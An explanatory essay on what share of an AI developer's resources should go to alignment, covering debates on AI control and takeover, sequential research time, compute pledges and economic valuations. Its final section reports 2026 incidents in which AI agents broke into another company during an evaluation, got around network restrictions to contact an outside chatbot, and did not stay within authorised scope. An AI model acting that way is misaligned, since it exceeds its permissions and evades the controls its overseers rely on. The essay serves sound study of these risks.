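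He suspects that Greenblatt's scenario depends on a shortage of computing power holding back capability research more than alignment research. He says the difference would have to be at least several orders of magnitude to make up for both alignment's smaller budget and its greater difficulty. But a 95-to-5 split gives capability research 19 times the effort, so if the two were equally difficult, alignment research would have to be 19 times as productive to keep up. That is a large difference, but only slightly more than one order of magnitude. It would have to reach a factor of 1,000 only if alignment were also about 50 times as hard.

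Two of his other objections would apply at almost any share. He is about 70% confident that any amount of AI labour able to solve alignment could also defeat humanity, however people divide it between copies and years, and he holds that partial alignment helps little, so going from 20% to 30% aligned wouldn't make a stronger system safe. He also expects the safety work that companies do for commercial reasons to contribute practically nothing to alignment, whereas optimists count on some alignment as a by-product of that work.

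### Difficulty and definition

Three days earlier, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had responded to a related argument by Rogero (2025). *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* argues that a system able to solve alignment would understand its own motives, see that they differ from ours and wonder why it should help.

Shlegeris answered that he doesn't normally imagine misaligned systems being unaware of their misalignment, but imagines people getting useful work out of them anyway. This approach, known as AI control, relies on monitoring and restricting systems rather than on the systems having good goals. Rogero suspects that any system smart enough to solve alignment could escape such controls.

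Greenblatt agreed with the post that such systems would be a serious threat, would often understand their own drives, and could take over if people deployed them widely without strong countermeasures. But he asked why Rogero assumed that their goals would be bad. Rogero said the premise implied it, since anyone who could build a powerful system with good goals wouldn't need its help with alignment. Greenblatt replied that aligning a system just capable enough to take over the research may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly.

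Rogero then asked whether "align" meant giving the system human values in full. Greenblatt said he instead meant a system that robustly pursues the intended aims when people rely on it for safety research, and that doesn't turn against them after thinking about its own motives. He suggested that their different definitions of alignment might explain their disagreement.

| Point in dispute | Greenblatt or Shlegeris | Rogero | What the dispute concerns |
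|---|---|---|---|
| Whether these systems would scheme by default | They may well not | Training gives competence but not goodness | Difficulty |
| What a system needs before people can rely on it | Robust pursuit of the intended aims in practice | A main motive to work out human values and act on them | Definition |
| Whether weaker systems are easier to align | Probably much easier | Hardly, since nobody can engineer goals into either kind | Both |
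| Whether misaligned systems can do useful safety work | Yes, under control | Probably not | What people can control |

Agreeing on a definition would settle only part of the disagreement, because Rogero would still expect the company to fail under Greenblatt's definition. He allows that some combination of narrow abilities and corrigibility might be enough, which is close to Greenblatt's standard, but he considers it well beyond current methods. The definition matters more for judging progress. Greenblatt would count a model that reliably does what its developers intend as a large step, while Rogero would ask what goals the model has and might see no progress.

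Greenblatt argued only that more effort would reduce the risk, not that 5% was a good budget or that companies should continue. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of takeover at 7% under the most favourable of five plans and 75% under the least favourable, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power towards a plausibly safe handover to AI systems. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D. The plans differ in political will and time as well as money, so the difference between 7% and 75% doesn't show what a larger budget alone would achieve.

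### Work that takes time whatever the budget

Greenblatt counted safety work in years as well as in numbers of workers. Soares has argued that the years are what matter. In his simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, because every step depends on the one before. If N people work on the problem, it takes at least

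max(25, 1,000/N) years

Twenty people would take 50 years to do the work, so money to hire 20 more would save 25 years. Hiring beyond 40 people would save no more time, and even 10,000 people would need 25 years.

He used this example against researchers who justify work that also advances capability by claiming "two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress". Suppose dangerous systems are 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 person-years of divisible research but brings those systems two years closer. That leaves only 24 years for the indivisible work, which takes 25, so the project has made success impossible. Alignment and capability progress don't trade off at a fixed rate, because completing divisible research doesn't shorten the work that has to be done in sequence.

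According to Soares, studying the behaviour of existing models is mostly divisible, since many people can make observations at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential. He points to fields where researchers built on a slightly wrong framework until a younger generation, who had learned the technical tools, found a better one. If alignment needs three such changes of framework, he says, 25 years would be fast. He is less worried about theoretical work that might also help capability, partly because it advances the sequential work.

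The argument's weak point is that nobody knows how much alignment work is sequential. One reader added that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach whichever conclusion suits their project. This problem applies to estimates of sequential time as much as to Soares's target.

*How hard a problem is alignment* measures the problem in person-years, a unit Soares distrusts. It rates AI safety as harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its guess is that 10 to 20% of the work is done, and it proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. Suppose 15% is done and the field has been growing by 25% a year. The work would then be finished in about 8.5 years at that rate, or about 6 years at 50% growth. If the remaining work is sequential, the extra researchers would make no difference to the date. The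 article also recommends gaining more time if possible, which would help whether or not the work is sequential.

### Whether computing power can replace years

AI systems that do research faster than people could change Soares's calculation, because speed shortens sequential work, which extra staff can't do. At 40 times human speed, 25 years of thought takes seven and a half months. Greenblatt supposed that a company has AI labour equal to 3 million person-years a year, running at 50 times human speed, and puts 20% of it into alignment. Two months would then provide the equivalent of about eight years of work by 10,000 top experts. A fixed share of a company's resources could therefore produce far more alignment research after automation than before it.

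This assumes that AI systems can do the sequential part. If they can only run more experiments and write more code, a company would complete the 900 divisible person-years in days but still lack the right concepts. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten a three-week training run, though purely theoretical work avoids that limit.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that trying to automate this work matters because there may be an enormous amount of it and human researchers are slow and scarce. It adopts the alignment researcher Jan Leike's goal of an "alignment MVP" ("minimum viable product"), AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. With such AI, a developer could do at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster.

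The developer's alignment share would achieve more only if automation helped alignment at least as much as capability. It might not, because alignment research gets worse feedback and so may be harder to automate. Soares expects people to have only a few years between the first general systems and the point of no return, and those systems may be good at engineering well before they can invent a better theory of minds.

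A developer could try to train the missing skills first, such as philosophical reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises the concern that this would speed up everything else too. Alignment and general AI research may need many of the same improvements, since current systems reason badly about messy concepts and are unreliable on tasks without a known answer. If so, making those improvements leaves d unchanged and shortens the time available for any work that still depends on people, which is the trade Soares warned against.

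### A third, and a fifth

Proposals for a minimum share are simpler than these models. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They reasoned that this spending should be comparable to that on capability, and noted that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

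In the allocation model, a share of one third is enough if each unit of capability effort needs half a unit of alignment effort. The *Science* article doesn't derive its figure this way, and its third also covers other work, including robustness and tests for dangerous abilities. The figure is best understood as a judgement that safety, which gets far less priority than capability, deserves a similar priority. A third would seem far too small to someone who agrees with Rogero, and wasteful to someone who thinks alignment comes with capability without extra effort.

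OpenAI made the best-known promise by a developer in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment over four years. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which planned to build an automated alignment researcher. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a sceptical commentary, lists the steps as developing a scalable training method, validating the resulting model and stress-testing the whole process. Its writer heard from people who thought alignment was important and hard and who had little hope for this plan, but admits that the sample was biased.

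The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured so far", so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If the number of chips doubled every year, a 20% share in 2023 would fall to 10% in the second year, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. According to a May 2024 *Fortune* report based on unnamed sources, the team never received the promised amount, and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

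So a public pledge gave the team little protection when the team competed with products for the same chips. A pledge would be easier to check if it were for a fraction of each year's total computing power and someone outside the company could inspect the accounts.

### What economists would spend

Economists ask how much reducing the risk is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones infers a value of about $10 million per life in the United States from the payments people accept for facing small risks of death. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to the average person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones also notes that the country gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

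The basic logic fits in one line. If V is the value of a life, y is income per person and r(x) is the risk of death when people spend a share x of their income on reducing it, spending should rise until

−r′(x) × V = y

For example, with V = $10 million and y = $86,000, spending another 1% of income costs each person $860. This is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk by at least 860/10,000,000, or about 1 in 11,600. For the United States, 1% of output is roughly $300 billion a year. Jones's full model adds uncertainty about the size of the risk and how well spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of output a year is justified even if people give no weight to future generations.

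The amount depends heavily on r′(x), the effect of an extra dollar, which nobody has measured. If the obstacle is work that must be done in sequence, extra money may achieve almost nothing however much people value their lives, and they should pay for delay instead. Jones's percentage is a share of national output, so it can't be compared directly with the share a company spends on alignment. Gan's best constant share of 14.8% is more comparable, but it covers one company's computing power and depends on curves that Gan chose.

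Some writers expect the market to pay for safety. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which treats safety and alignment as AI capabilities, finds some truth in the idea that they will improve with scale because people will pay for safety in critical uses, but says in a heading that AI safety will not be solved on its own. Jones's calculation suggests one reason, which is that a company can't bill everyone whose risk of death it lowers, even though a customer will pay to stop a coding model from deleting files.

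### What developers actually spend

No leading developer appears to have published the share of its money, staff or computing power that went to alignment in 2025 or 2026, and there is no reliable public estimate across companies. The figure of 5% comes up repeatedly, but as an assumption. Greenblatt supposed it, Rogero found it plausible without citing accounts, and Gan's model starts from it, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

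Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because definitions of alignment work differ. A company with 1,000 units of resources might spend 50 on preventing takeover, 100 on stopping models from gaming their tests and 150 on training them to be helpful and honest with customers. Its alignment share would be 5%, 15% or 30%, depending on which of these count. The company would probably report 30%. Greenblatt's definition gives 5%, and Rogero thinks the other 250 units contribute nothing.

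Writers who give no figures still distinguish between levels of commitment. *Ten people on the inside* describes how much support safety work might have within a company. The highest level is a "safety case" regime, in which the risk would be minimal if every developer followed the same standards. According to the post, competition makes that level of caution unlikely. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a hypothetical developer, Magma, whose sole objective is to minimise the risk of takeover by AI or by people. It offers rules for dividing limited resources between goals as circumstances change, rather than one permanent percentage. Such a plan is more realistic than a fixed share but harder for outsiders to enforce, and its writer doesn't intend it to be enforceable.

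### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, *Axios* reported. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

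In September, OpenAI stopped a training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in that run had got around network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

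A pause in capability work raises the alignment share substantially only if the idle resources move to alignment. Suppose a company that spends 5% on alignment stops all capability work for two weeks of the year and leaves the staff and chips idle. Its alignment share for the year rises to about 5.2%. If the company moves all of those staff and chips to alignment instead, the share rises to about 8.7%. Either version adds two weeks of what Soares calls sequential time, or 1/650 of his 25 years. Two weeks can be enough for a company to repair its security, but it is much too short for the kind of research he thinks is scarce.

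Longer restraint could matter more, and it doesn't have to compete with alignment spending. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort to slow capability development but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. It argues that learning how to make AI systems safe, especially automated alignment researchers, is worth serious effort even if one expects alignment to be difficult. It also warns that the available forms of restraint have downsides, which could come to outweigh the benefits even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.
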